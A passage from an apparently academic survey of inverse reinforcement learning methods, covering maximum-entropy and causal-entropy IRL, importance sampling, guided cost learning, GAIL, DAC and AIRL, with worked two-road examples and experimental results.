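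The demonstrations supply f̃, but predicting D(s) takes a model. Listing every path is impractical because their number grows exponentially with length. Two passes through the states avoid this:

- The backward pass starts at the end of the horizon, where every state has weight 1. For each earlier state and action, it averages the weights of the next states, using their transition probabilities, and multiplies by the exponential of the current reward. A state's weight is the sum over its actions, and the probability of an action is its share of that sum.
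- The forward pass starts from the initial state and spreads probability forward, one step at a time, using those action probabilities and the dynamics. Adding up the probabilities over time gives D(s).

For a full transition table and trajectories of length L, the two passes take on the order of |S|²|A|L operations, and the learner repeats them after every change to the reward. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) extends the calculation to demonstrations of different lengths. The basic version takes |S|²|A|L² operations, but padding the shorter trajectories with a dummy state in which nothing more happens makes the count linear in L.

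Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to taxi routes in Pittsburgh. Their road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (moves from one segment to another). A full transition table would have 90 billion entries per action, but each segment leads to only a few others, so each step of a pass needs to process only about 900,000 transitions. They saved more time by considering only reasonably good paths.

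The GPS data covered 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, Ziebart and colleagues predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations:

| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model (better version) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
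| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gains over the other learned models are statistically significant but small. The test did involve a mild form of transfer, because the model used the same weights for every destination, and each destination slightly changes the decision process by ending the trip in a different place.

### The action-by-action model and Bayesian IRL

The action-by-action model in the table chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q*(s,a), where Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share the first turn. The action-by-action model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while maximum-entropy IRL gives each a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider the uneven split a defect. But it isn't obvious which split is right for human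 drivers, because a driver may think of the two routes that share a turn as one option if they are nearly identical.

Bayesian IRL has also used the action-by-action model. It computes a probability distribution over all rewards, given the demonstrations and a prior, rather than a single best reward. For a traveller who may also dislike the short cut, the distribution would form a ridge along the line w/2 + k = 1.39, which would at least make the ambiguity visible.

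The drawback is that judging how well a reward explains the demonstrations requires computing its Q*, so a method that samples 10,000 candidate rewards has to solve, or at least update, 10,000 planning problems. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes Bayesian IRL as difficult to scale and notes that researchers had so far demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

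### When outcomes depend on chance

Pittsburgh's roads are deterministic in this model, but the short cut is not. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the transition probabilities:

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ·f(τ)) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

With w = 2.77, the exponential of the reward is 16 for reaching the town and 1 for the ditch. The formula then gives the following predictions:

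| Trajectory | Weight | Predicted probability | Soft-optimal traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to town | 16 | 65% | 80% |
| Short cut to town | 16 × 0.5 = 8 | 33% | 10% |
| Short cut to ditch | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2% | 10% |

The formula predicts that the traveller takes the road on 65% of trips instead of 80%. It also implies that the short cut succeeds on 94% of attempts (8 out of 8.5), when the true figure is 50% whatever the traveller does. Gleave and Toyer explain that, under this formula, an agent can in effect choose a favorable outcome in exchange for a reduction in reward equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Here the reduction is only ln 2 = 0.69, so the formula makes the traveller look like a risk-taker.

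Estimates of the reward are also wrong. The predicted share for the road stays below two thirds for every w, so no w fits the observed 80%. If the learner matches the arrival rate of 90% instead, it gets w = ln 3 = 1.10, less than half the true value.

The published backward and forward passes add another error. Snoswell and colleagues found, and Ziebart confirmed to them, that the passes only approximate the formula's predictions when outcomes are random. In the two-road example, the backward pass uses the formula's optimistic weights, but the forward pass uses the real dynamics. The predicted arrival rate then never exceeds 83%, so a learner fitted to a 90% rate would keep raising w forever.

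Snoswell and colleagues' exact algorithm removes this second error and improved the learned rewards in their experiments. They also replaced the original heuristic argument for the formula with a proper derivation, showing that among the distributions that match the expert's feature counts, the formula gives the one closest to the dynamics alone in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But this does not make the distribution achievable, as the 94% success rate shows.

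Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behavior. Their unsimplified version solves a deterministic problem for each way that chance could turn out, then averages the results. On half of all days the short cut works, and the traveller chooses each route equally often. On the other days only the road reaches the town, and the traveller takes it 94% of the time. The average is 72%, which is closer to 80% but still wrong, because the calculation assumes the traveller knows before setting out whether the short cut will work.

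### Maximum causal entropy

Brian Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes this foreknowledge by letting each action depend only on the past and the current state. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from random transitions. Maximizing both favors actions with uncertain outcomes, so the causal version maximizes only the part from the agent's choices.

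The derivation solves a constrained optimization problem, maximizing causal entropy over policies whose feature counts match the expert's. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each feature constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each action probability to zero. The solution is the soft-optimal policy, with the multipliers θ as the reward weights.

In practice, the correction changes one line of the backward pass. Leaving out discounting, the two versions are

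- original: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp V(s')
- causal: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

The short cut's value is ln(0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.14 in the original version and 0.5 × 2.77 = 1.39 in the causal version. The road's value is 2.77 in both, so its share is 65% in the original version and 80% in the causal one. The two versions agree if every action has a single outcome. The correction adds almost no computation to the pass.

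The gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus the predicted ones, and in the two-road example it now reaches zero at the correct value, w = 2.77.

Gleave and Toyer also derive the method as maximum likelihood, which allows a neural network to replace the weighted sum of features. The maximum-entropy justification no longer applies with a neural network, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

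The two derivations agree exactly only if next states in the demonstrations occur in proportion to P, and in a small dataset they won't. Suppose the traveller takes the short cut on 20 of 100 trips and reaches the town on 8 of those 20 instead of the expected 10. The arrival rate is then 88%, and matching it gives w = 2.31, although the traveller's choices have not changed. A learner that knows p can ignore the outcomes and use only the choices. With 100 trips, its estimate of w has a standard error of about 0.5, compared with 0.75 for matching arrivals. Matching arrivals would therefore need more than twice as many demonstrations for the same precision. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) note that using the model to remove this kind of noise makes better use of limited data.

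Maximum causal entropy is still used. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with very large numbers of players.

The entropy principle selects a policy but leaves the reward ambiguous. Snoswell and colleagues write that their version leads to a unique reward, but this can only be true if the chosen features rule out potential shaping. For example, if the features include both arriving in the town and taking the short cut, every pair of w and k with w/2 + k = 1.39 still matches the traveller's counts.

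### Continuous states and actions

The passes need a finite list of states, and a grid over a continuous system soon becomes too large. A continuous system can be solved exactly without a grid if the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. The exponential of the reward is then a Gaussian curve, whose integral has a known formula, so matrix calculations replace the sums over states. The soft-optimal policy is a Gaussian centered on a linear function of the state.

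Suppose a driver is x meters from the center of the lane and makes a single correction u, with cost ru² + q(x + u)². The soft-optimal correction has mean −xq/(q + r) and variance 1/(2(q + r)). If drivers correct three quarters of the error on average, with a variance of 1/8, then q = 3 and r = 1.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, point out that a quadratic reward fitted around one path does not readily generalize to other states unless the task really has a quadratic reward. Their method allows general rewards and nonlinear dynamics, as long as the dynamics are known and deterministic.

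They start from the maximum-entropy formula, in which the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The difficult part is the normalizing constant, an integral over every possible sequence. They approximate the total reward near the demonstration by a quadratic, which makes the integral Gaussian. With g for the gradient of the total reward with respect to the d action values, and H for its matrix of second derivatives, the log-likelihood is approximately

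½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

H is negative near a peak of the reward, so the first term penalizes rewards that a small change to the demonstrated actions would have increased. The second term favors rewards that have a sharp peak at the demonstration. It also excludes a constant reward, which has zero gradient everywhere but no peak.

Both g and H depend on the dynamics, because changing one action affects all later states. The method needs derivatives of the dynamics only along the demonstrated path, so it never has to plan under a candidate reward. The exact calculation takes time cubic in the path's length and the number of action dimensions. Ignoring the curvature of the dynamics makes the time linear in the path's length.

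Levine and Koltun tested the method on simulated robot arms whose state has two dimensions per link. Maximum-entropy IRL on a grid became impractical beyond two links, while the local method handled longer arms with little loss in reward quality. It also learned from human driving in a simulator with continuous steering, gas and brakes. The learned aggressive style averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 km/h for the human driver. The tailgating style matched less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h against 115.3 km/h. Since the human drivers' true rewards are unknown, the driving tests can show how well the method imitates them but not whether it recovered the right reward.

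This local method assumes only that the expert could not improve the path by small changes. This helps when, for example, a skilled driver takes every turn well but chooses a poor route. However, the method ignores what the choice of route reveals, so it could learn from the traveller's steering along the road but not from the decision to take that road.

*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) replaces the quadratic approximation with sampling. The method repeatedly adjusts a sequence of actions to lower its cost, adding random noise each time. It is still model-based because it calculates each adjustment by differentiating through the given dynamics. Its tests covered single-vehicle and multi-vehicle driving, with both linear and neural-network cost functions.

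### Nonlinear, unknown and underactuated systems

Osa and colleagues say that model-based IRL is hard to apply to systems with nonlinear dynamics and to underactuated systems, which have fewer independent controls than ways to move. This claim combines several problems that should be considered separately.

Model-based methods can handle nonlinear dynamics. A transition table can represent any dynamics on a small grid, and the robot arms in Levine and Koltun's work are nonlinear. The exact Gaussian solution requires linear dynamics, but it is only one of several model-based methods.

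Unknown dynamics are an obstacle to all the methods above, even if the system is linear. Osa and colleagues give the example of contact between deformable objects, which is hard to model. The learner would first have to estimate the dynamics from experience.

Underactuation is, if anything, a reason to use a model, because an underactuated robot cannot follow every path and a planner must rule out the infeasible ones. In an earlier chapter, Osa and colleagues say that using the dynamics is potentially critical for such robots. A car is underactuated too, since no control moves it directly sideways, so the driving experiment applies model-based IRL to a nonlinear, underactuated system. Model-free methods can also handle underactuated robots by running many trials, and the better choice probably depends on whether those trials or an accurate model would be easier to get.

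### How the balance shifted

The table of IRL methods in Osa and colleagues' 2018 survey has 14 model-based and four model-free entries. The count is slightly imprecise because one model-based work appears twice and guided cost learning, which has both labels in the survey, counts here as model-free.

The 14-to-4 majority for model-based works describes the field's first decade or so better than its direction in 2018. All but one of the model-based works date from 2012 or earlier, while three of the four model-free works came later. Gleave and Toyer's 2022 account does not count methods, but it also suggests a shift toward model-free ones. It cites guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, neither of which requires a known model, as examples of scaling to continuous control of simulated robots.

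### Language models

In text generation, the dynamics are known. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. The transition is deterministic, so there is no need to estimate it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) connects IRL with post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant.

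Because each token has a single outcome, the original maximum-entropy formula is correct here and agrees with the causal version. But the exact calculation is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. In a road network, many routes pass through the same intersection, so the backward pass can calculate its value once and reuse it. This doesn't help with text, because two different texts never become the same state. Methods for text therefore have to approximate the sum over replies, for example by sampling.

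Knowing the transition is also not enough to determine what the writer wants. For deterministic dynamics without discounting, Gleave and Toyer's formula implies that a reply's total reward is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A language model trained to imitate the demonstrations already estimates those probabilities. Without further restrictions on the reward, IRL would therefore only return the log π reward again, and the demonstrations would not determine how to divide a reply's total reward among its tokens.

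We also lack a model of what happens outside the reply. When a user answers or an assistant runs a search, the next state contains text that the assistant did not choose and whose probabilities are unknown. If the demonstrations come from assistants who often asked clarifying questions because their users usually answered, the log π reward would assign value to asking in itself. An assistant trained on it would keep asking users who never reply.

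## Estimating the trajectory distribution from samples

The feature counts that maximum-entropy IRL predicts from a candidate reward are averages over trajectories, so a learner can estimate them from samples instead of iterating over every state. If it does not know the transition probabilities, it can run some policy in the environment and use importance sampling to reweight the recorded trajectories so that they approximate the distribution predicted from the candidate reward.

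### Reweighting trajectories

Let T(τ) be the product of all the transition probabilities along a trajectory τ, including the probability of its first state. Suppose the learner wants to predict averages under the distribution

P(τ) = T(τ) U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where U(τ) is the product of the action probabilities of some known base policy. The normalizing constant Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories.

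The learner cannot draw trajectories from P, but it can draw them from a sampling policy of its own choice. That policy produces τ with probability T(τ)B(τ), where B(τ) is the product of its action probabilities. Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by T(τ)B(τ) gives

Z(θ) = Σ T(τ)B(τ) × [ T(τ)U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / (T(τ)B(τ)) ], summed over trajectories τ.

This is the average of the bracket over sampled trajectories, and T(τ) cancels inside the bracket. The learner can do without the transition probabilities because the environment has already applied them, by producing likely outcomes more often than unlikely ones. What remains is a weight for each sampled trajectory:

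ρ(τ) = [U(τ) / B(τ)] × exp(θ·f(τ)).

The mean weight estimates Z. The predicted feature counts are approximately Σ ρ(τ)f(τ) / Σ ρ(τ), summed over the samples.

In the two-road example, suppose the learner makes 100 trips, choosing each route by coin flip. The road takes 50 of them to town, and the short cut takes 25 to town and 25 to the ditch. If the coin flip is also the base policy, U/B is 1, so a trip to town has weight exp(w) and a trip to the ditch has weight 1. At w = 0 the predicted arrival rate is 75%, below the traveller's 90%, so w has to rise. At w = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 the prediction is (75 × 3) / (75 × 3 + 25) = 90%, and the search stops without the learner having estimated p.

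The true value is 2.77, but sampling does not cause the error. When the base policy is a coin flip, P is the original maximum-entropy distribution, which gives the same 1.10 even when the learner knows p exactly.

### Which distributions allow the cancellation

The transition probabilities cancel only if the target distribution contains T(τ) exactly once. The simpler formula exp(θ·f(τ))/Z(θ) leaves T(τ) out, so in a random environment its weights would have the unknown T(τ) in the denominator. In a deterministic environment, T(τ) is the same for every trajectory the learner can produce from a given start, so leaving it out does no harm.

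The causal version of maximum entropy also contains T(τ) once, so the dynamics cancel there too. But its action probabilities depend on soft values, which are averages over future outcomes, so the learner would have to estimate those values before it could compute any weights.

The recovered reward also depends on the base policy. Snoswell and colleagues show that maximum-entropy IRL and the method below solve the same problem with different base distributions, and that the two coincide if the base policy is uniform and all trajectories have the same length. Any other base policy changes the answer. If the base policy takes the road on 80% of trips, it reaches town 90% of the time, and the learner estimates w = 0. The recovered reward reflects only how the expert departs from the base policy. The sampling policy, by contrast, affects only the noise in the estimate.

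### Relative entropy IRL

In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) used this cancellation to build a model-free method. Among trajectory distributions whose feature counts roughly match the expert's, they look for the one closest to the base distribution T(τ)U(τ) in relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). The solution is the distribution P above.

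The method has to match each feature of the demonstrations only to within a tolerance, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. A feature whose mismatch stays within its tolerance gets a weight of zero, so with few demonstrations the method ignores small differences that could be due to chance.

Boularias and colleagues compared relative entropy IRL with maximum-entropy IRL using a learned model. Both learners had ten demonstrations and a varying number of trajectories sampled from a uniformly random policy. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, both recovered a reward close to the true one. On a 50-by-50 grid, relative entropy IRL came close to the true reward with only ten sampled trajectories, while the model-based learner failed to recover the large reward at the goal.

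The difference probably comes from what the model-based learner knew in advance. On the racetrack, it had a list of the possible next states for each action and only had to estimate how often an action succeeded. On the grid, trajectories started from random places, and the learned model was inaccurate. So the experiment is evidence against using a badly estimated model, but not against using one whose structure is mostly known. To evaluate the recovered rewards, Boularias and colleagues also used the true transition probabilities to compute policies from them. In practice, someone who learned a reward this way would still need a model or more interaction to find a good policy for it.

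The hardest test was ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Ten of 17 recorded human attempts served as demonstrations for the algorithm, and slightly disturbed versions of the other seven served as starting points for learning to play. The reward had 290 features. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a catch every time. A model-free variant of maximum margin planning needed more samples.

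### Why long tasks need so many trajectories

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the importance-sampling estimate of Z is unbiased if every trajectory has a positive chance of being sampled. But an unbiased estimate can still be almost useless at any realistic sample size.

Suppose the sampling policy picks between two actions evenly and the target picks them 80/20 at every step. A step has weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the sampler picked the favored action and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 otherwise. The mean weight is 1, and the mean squared weight is

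0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36.

A trajectory's weight is the product over its steps, so with independent steps the mean squared weight is 1.36 to the power of the length. A common rule of thumb divides the number of samples by this figure to get the number of draws from the target that would be equally informative:

| Steps | Mean squared weight | Worth of 1,000 sampled trajectories |
|---|---|---|
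| 1 | 1.36 | 735 |
| 5 | 4.65 | 215 |
| 20 | about 469 | about 2 |
| 50 | about 4.8 million | effectively none |

At 20 steps, a typical trajectory from the target distribution has about 16 favored actions. A sampler that chooses actions with equal probability produces 16 or more in only about six of every 1,000 trajectories, and those six carry 63% of the total weight on average. At 50 steps, the learner would need nearly ten million trajectories from this sampler to get as much information as two drawn from the target.

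Ten trajectories of 100 steps were enough on the grid, perhaps because the learner did not need an accurate average there. If the expert regularly reaches the goal and random wandering rarely does, even a crude estimate shows that the goal's weight should rise. Estimating how much it should rise is harder. A task in which the alternatives differ only slightly from expert behavior would also be harder.

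A better sampler helps a lot. If the sampling policy picks the favored action 70% of the time, the mean squared weight is only 1.05 per step, and 1,000 trajectories of 20 steps have an effective sample size of about 390. But an overconfident sampler can do far worse than the coin flip. If it picks the favored action 99% of the time, the mean squared weight rises to 4.65 per step, because the other action gets a very large weight on the rare occasions it is picked.

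### Sampling near the demonstrations

One way to get a better sampler is to start from the expert's demonstrations. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) generated 50 noisy variations of one demonstrated path of a simulated point mass. They chose the cost (the negative of a reward) that made the demonstration most likely within this set. After each round, they added the path that was optimal under the current cost and refitted the cost. They assumed that a model of the dynamics was given and that noisier controls had a lower cost.

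In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013), Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues developed path-integral IRL for robot arms. The method requires only that a demonstration be better than nearby alternatives, and it penalizes the absolute size of the weights so that unhelpful features drop out. They used it to learn how an arm should choose among joint positions that put the hand in the same place, and to learn a cost function for planning grasping motions.

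Path-integral IRL omits the division by the sampling probability. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) tested the effect on a point mass, using 40 demonstrations from known distributions. Without the division, the learner recovered roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated how much the paths varied. In maximum-entropy IRL, this variation indicates how much the expert cares about deviations, so misestimating it makes the recovered reward wrong.

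Samples near the demonstrations also provide little information about trajectories far from them. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) raises this objection and instead generates each new trajectory with an optimal-control solver. In three obstacle courses, the method converged in two to six iterations while using only the most recent trajectory to update the cost. Path-integral IRL, with 20 noisy variations of the demonstration, did not learn to avoid the obstacles. The paper attributes that failure partly to two features that pulled the point mass in opposite directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling. The solver-based method needs fewer samples because it uses a model of the dynamics.

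### Guided cost learning

The best distribution to sample from is the target distribution itself. In a deterministic environment, sampling trajectories in proportion to exp(−cost) gives them all the same importance weight, so one trajectory is enough to compute Z exactly. But a learner that could sample this way would already have solved the control problem for the current cost, and the cost changes during learning.

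Finn, Levine and Abbeel's answer was to improve the sampler and the cost together. Guided cost learning works as follows:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller a few times and add the trajectories to those from earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost, lowering it on the demonstrations and raising it on the sampled trajectories in proportion to their weights.
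4. Change the controller slightly, toward lower cost and higher entropy, and go back to step 2.

The cost changes after each small improvement to the controller, so the learner never solves the control problem from scratch. The entropy term in step 4 guards against the overconfident sampler described above. When Finn and colleagues removed this term in the point-mass test, the paths lost all variation.

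Trajectories from earlier rounds came from different controllers, so the denominator of each trajectory's weight is its average probability under all the controllers used so far. This lets the learner keep using old data, which matters on a real robot.

Because the cost function is a neural network, it may be able to lower the cost of the demonstrations without lowering the cost of any sampled trajectory, in which case the estimated likelihood rises without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened with small batches. To prevent it, they added the demonstrations to the sample set, so that lowering the demonstrations' cost also raises the estimate of Z. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) explains the same step as a way to cover low-cost trajectories that the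 sampler misses, and shows that the method is equivalent to a form of adversarial training.

A flexible cost function also makes the reward more ambiguous. Guided cost learning therefore favors cost functions that change at a steady rate along a trajectory and keep falling as a demonstration proceeds. The second preference suits tasks where the aim is to reach a goal. Like an anchor, both preferences are assumptions about the reward that the demonstrations cannot confirm.

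Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path-integral IRL on three simulated tasks: navigating around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm. All three methods used the same kind of neural-network cost function. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than the two older methods, which usually did not improve with extra samples because all their samples came from the same fixed distribution.

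They then taught a real PR2, a two-armed research robot, to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. People gave 20 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's arm. The dish had to end up unbroken in the right slot, and the pouring score is the share of almonds that landed in the target cup. Sample counts are in brackets, with two counts where the robot poured at two cup positions:

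| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 0% (100) | 100% (90) | 100% (90) |
| Pouring almonds | 10% (150, 150) | 84.7% (75, 130) | 34% (75, 130) |

The counts don't include any trajectories needed to train a new controller on a learned cost function. Each trajectory lasted five seconds, so even 130 of them is about 11 minutes of motion.

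The last column matters most for transfer. The controller trained alongside the cost poured well, but a new controller trained on the same cost got only a third of the almonds into the cup. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex motions the learned cost describes the task only near the trajectories seen in training. They suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. This is reasonable if the goal is to pour almonds, but it makes the method a way of imitating the expert, with the cost as a training tool. On the dish task, the learned cost did work for new target positions.

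Later work has kept importance sampling but tried to reduce its burden. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and criticizes earlier deep methods for needing long demonstrations and having to collect every trajectory before training could start. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the sequences. From each state along the way, their method samples short sequences of controls, weights them, and compares the results with the matching stretch of the demonstrations. In the 80/20 example, cutting the sequence from 20 steps to five makes 1,000 samples worth 215 rather than two. However, the method finds only locally good behavior and needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, which a physical robot cannot do.

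### A learned model inside the sampler

Guided cost learning is hard to classify as either model-based or model-free. Osa and colleagues discuss it in their section on model-based methods, but write that it needs a black-box simulator and no explicit model of the dynamics.

The confusion arises because only half of the method is model-free. The cost update needs only sampled trajectories and their probabilities under the controllers. The controller update, however, fits a separate linear model of the next state, with Gaussian noise, for each of the 100 time steps, and then uses the standard solution for linear dynamics and quadratic costs to improve the controller. The linear models hold only near the recent trajectories, so the controller is allowed to change only a little in each round.

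The learner also fits a rough global model, a mixture of Gaussians over states, actions and next states, to all the data collected so far. This model is too crude to plan with, but it provides a starting estimate for the linear models. Finn and colleagues say that it dramatically reduces the number of samples they need. Guided cost learning as they ran it is partly model-based under the definition used here, which includes learned models.

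Replacing the controller update with a model-free reinforcement learning algorithm, while leaving the cost update as it is, would make the whole method model-free. The method would then probably need many more than 130 trajectories to learn to pour.

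## Adversarial methods and the cost of interaction

Many later methods treat guided cost learning's alternating updates of the cost and the controller as moves in a game. One player picks a reward f under which the expert outperforms the learner, and the other picks a policy π to remove that advantage:

min over π, max over f of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f),

where J(π, f) is the expected return of policy π under reward f, and π_E is the expert's policy. If no reward in the allowed class separates the expert from the learner, the learner also does as well as the expert under the true reward, as long as the true reward is in the class.

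In the two-road example, suppose the learner starts by taking the road on half its trips and the short cut on the rest. The traveller takes the road on 80% of trips, so the traveller scores higher than the learner under a reward for taking the road, and the learner starts taking it more often. If the learner overshoots to 95%, the traveller scores higher under a reward for taking the short cut. The game settles at 80% without the learner having to work out what the traveller wants.

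### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that if the reward can be any function of state and action, recovering it with maximum causal entropy IRL and then optimizing it produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy. Someone who only wants the behavior can therefore match occupancies directly, without recovering a reward.

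Exact matching doesn't work with a small set of demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair that happens to be missing from them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, instead minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a smoother measure of the difference between the two occupancies. A classifier can estimate it from samples. This classifier, called the discriminator, outputs the probability D(s,a) that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. GAIL repeats three steps:

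1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
3. Improve the policy slightly, using −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward.

Step 3 uses TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. No step needs the transition probabilities, so GAIL is model-free.

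Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, six of them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The experts were policies that they had trained with TRPO on the true reward. Each demonstrated trajectory supplied about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives the average scores for the smallest set of demonstrations on five of the tasks, together with the number of steps that GAIL's learner took:

| Task | Demonstrated trajectories | Behavior cloning | GAIL | Expert | Learner steps |
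|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| Hopper (one-legged) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 | 25 million |
| Ant (four-legged) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 75 million |
| Reacher (two-link arm) | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 | 10 million |

GAIL matched the HalfCheetah expert using 200 demonstrated state-action pairs, but its learner took 25 million steps in the environment. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL is not particularly efficient in its use of environment interaction. It needed about as much as TRPO had needed to train the experts, so the demonstrations replaced the hand-written reward without reducing the interaction needed.

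GAIL's advantage over behavior cloning also depends on the task and on how much of each trajectory is used. Ho and Ermon made the task harder by thinning out the trajectories. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) copied this setup in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, keeping only every twentieth step, and noted that behavior cloning is competitive with GAIL when given the full trajectories. On Reacher, behavior cloning did better than GAIL even with thinned data.

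Guided cost learning, by contrast, needed at most 13,000 steps to learn to pour almonds. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but Ho and Ermon expect a model-free method to need more interaction than one that, like guided cost learning, fits models of the dynamics.

### Reusing old experience

GAIL collects a new batch of experience, typically 50,000 steps on the MuJoCo tasks, for every policy update, because both the discriminator and TRPO need data from the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues' discriminator-actor-critic (DAC) keeps all past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. To train the policy, it uses TD3 instead of TRPO. TD3 is off-policy, so it can learn from the actions of earlier policies.

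The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far. Correcting for this would require giving each buffer sample an importance weight, the current policy's occupancy divided by the buffer's. These ratios are hard to estimate and can make the updates very noisy, so Kostrikov and colleagues leave them out and report that the method still works well.

DAC reduced interaction by a factor of ten on average. That reduction would cut GAIL's 25 million steps to 2.5 million. A robot that makes 20 decisions per second would then need about 35 hours of continuous motion instead of two weeks.

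Kostrikov and colleagues also found that the formula for the reward can matter as much as what the discriminator has learned. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the learner gains by prolonging the episode. In their example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a perfectly trained discriminator, a learner that goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing gets a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct path.

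The alternative reward log D is never positive, so the learner gains by ending the episode early. This suits tasks that the agent should finish quickly but is harmful in tasks where the agent has to stay upright. A built-in preference for shorter or longer episodes can produce good results even without demonstrations. GAIL's high scores on walking tasks, where a fall usually ends the episode, are therefore weaker evidence about its learned reward than they seem. DAC removes the preference by adding a marked "episode over" state and learning a reward for it as for any other state.

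### Why GAIL's discriminator is not a reusable reward

Kang points out that the log-odds of an optimal discriminator are the logarithm of the expert's occupancy divided by the learner's. They therefore depend on the learner as well as the expert. In the two-road example, the discriminator outputs the following:

| Learner's road share | D for the road | D for the short cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
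| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 |

The discriminator indicates how the learner should change its policy to match the traveller. Once the two match, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so the reward is constant and every policy is optimal. A new agent trained with the final discriminator after the road repair would be training on noise.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives at the end. Their method, AIRL, uses

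D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which it can compute. The log-odds are now f − log π(a|s). Training the policy on these log-odds amounts to maximizing f plus an entropy bonus, as in soft-optimal control. When the learner matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, f equals log π_E(a|s) instead of becoming constant.

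But this is the log π reward, which behavior cloning provides without any interaction. AIRL therefore needs another step, which splits f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is the reward to keep, and h accounts for any potential-based shaping. At the solution, h should be the expert's value function V.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under certain conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and the states must be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

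1. With a state-only reward r, log π_E(a|s) equals r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).
2. Setting this equal to f and rearranging puts a function of s on one side and γ(V(s') − h(s')) on the other.
3. If two next states can follow the same s, V − h must therefore have the same value at both.
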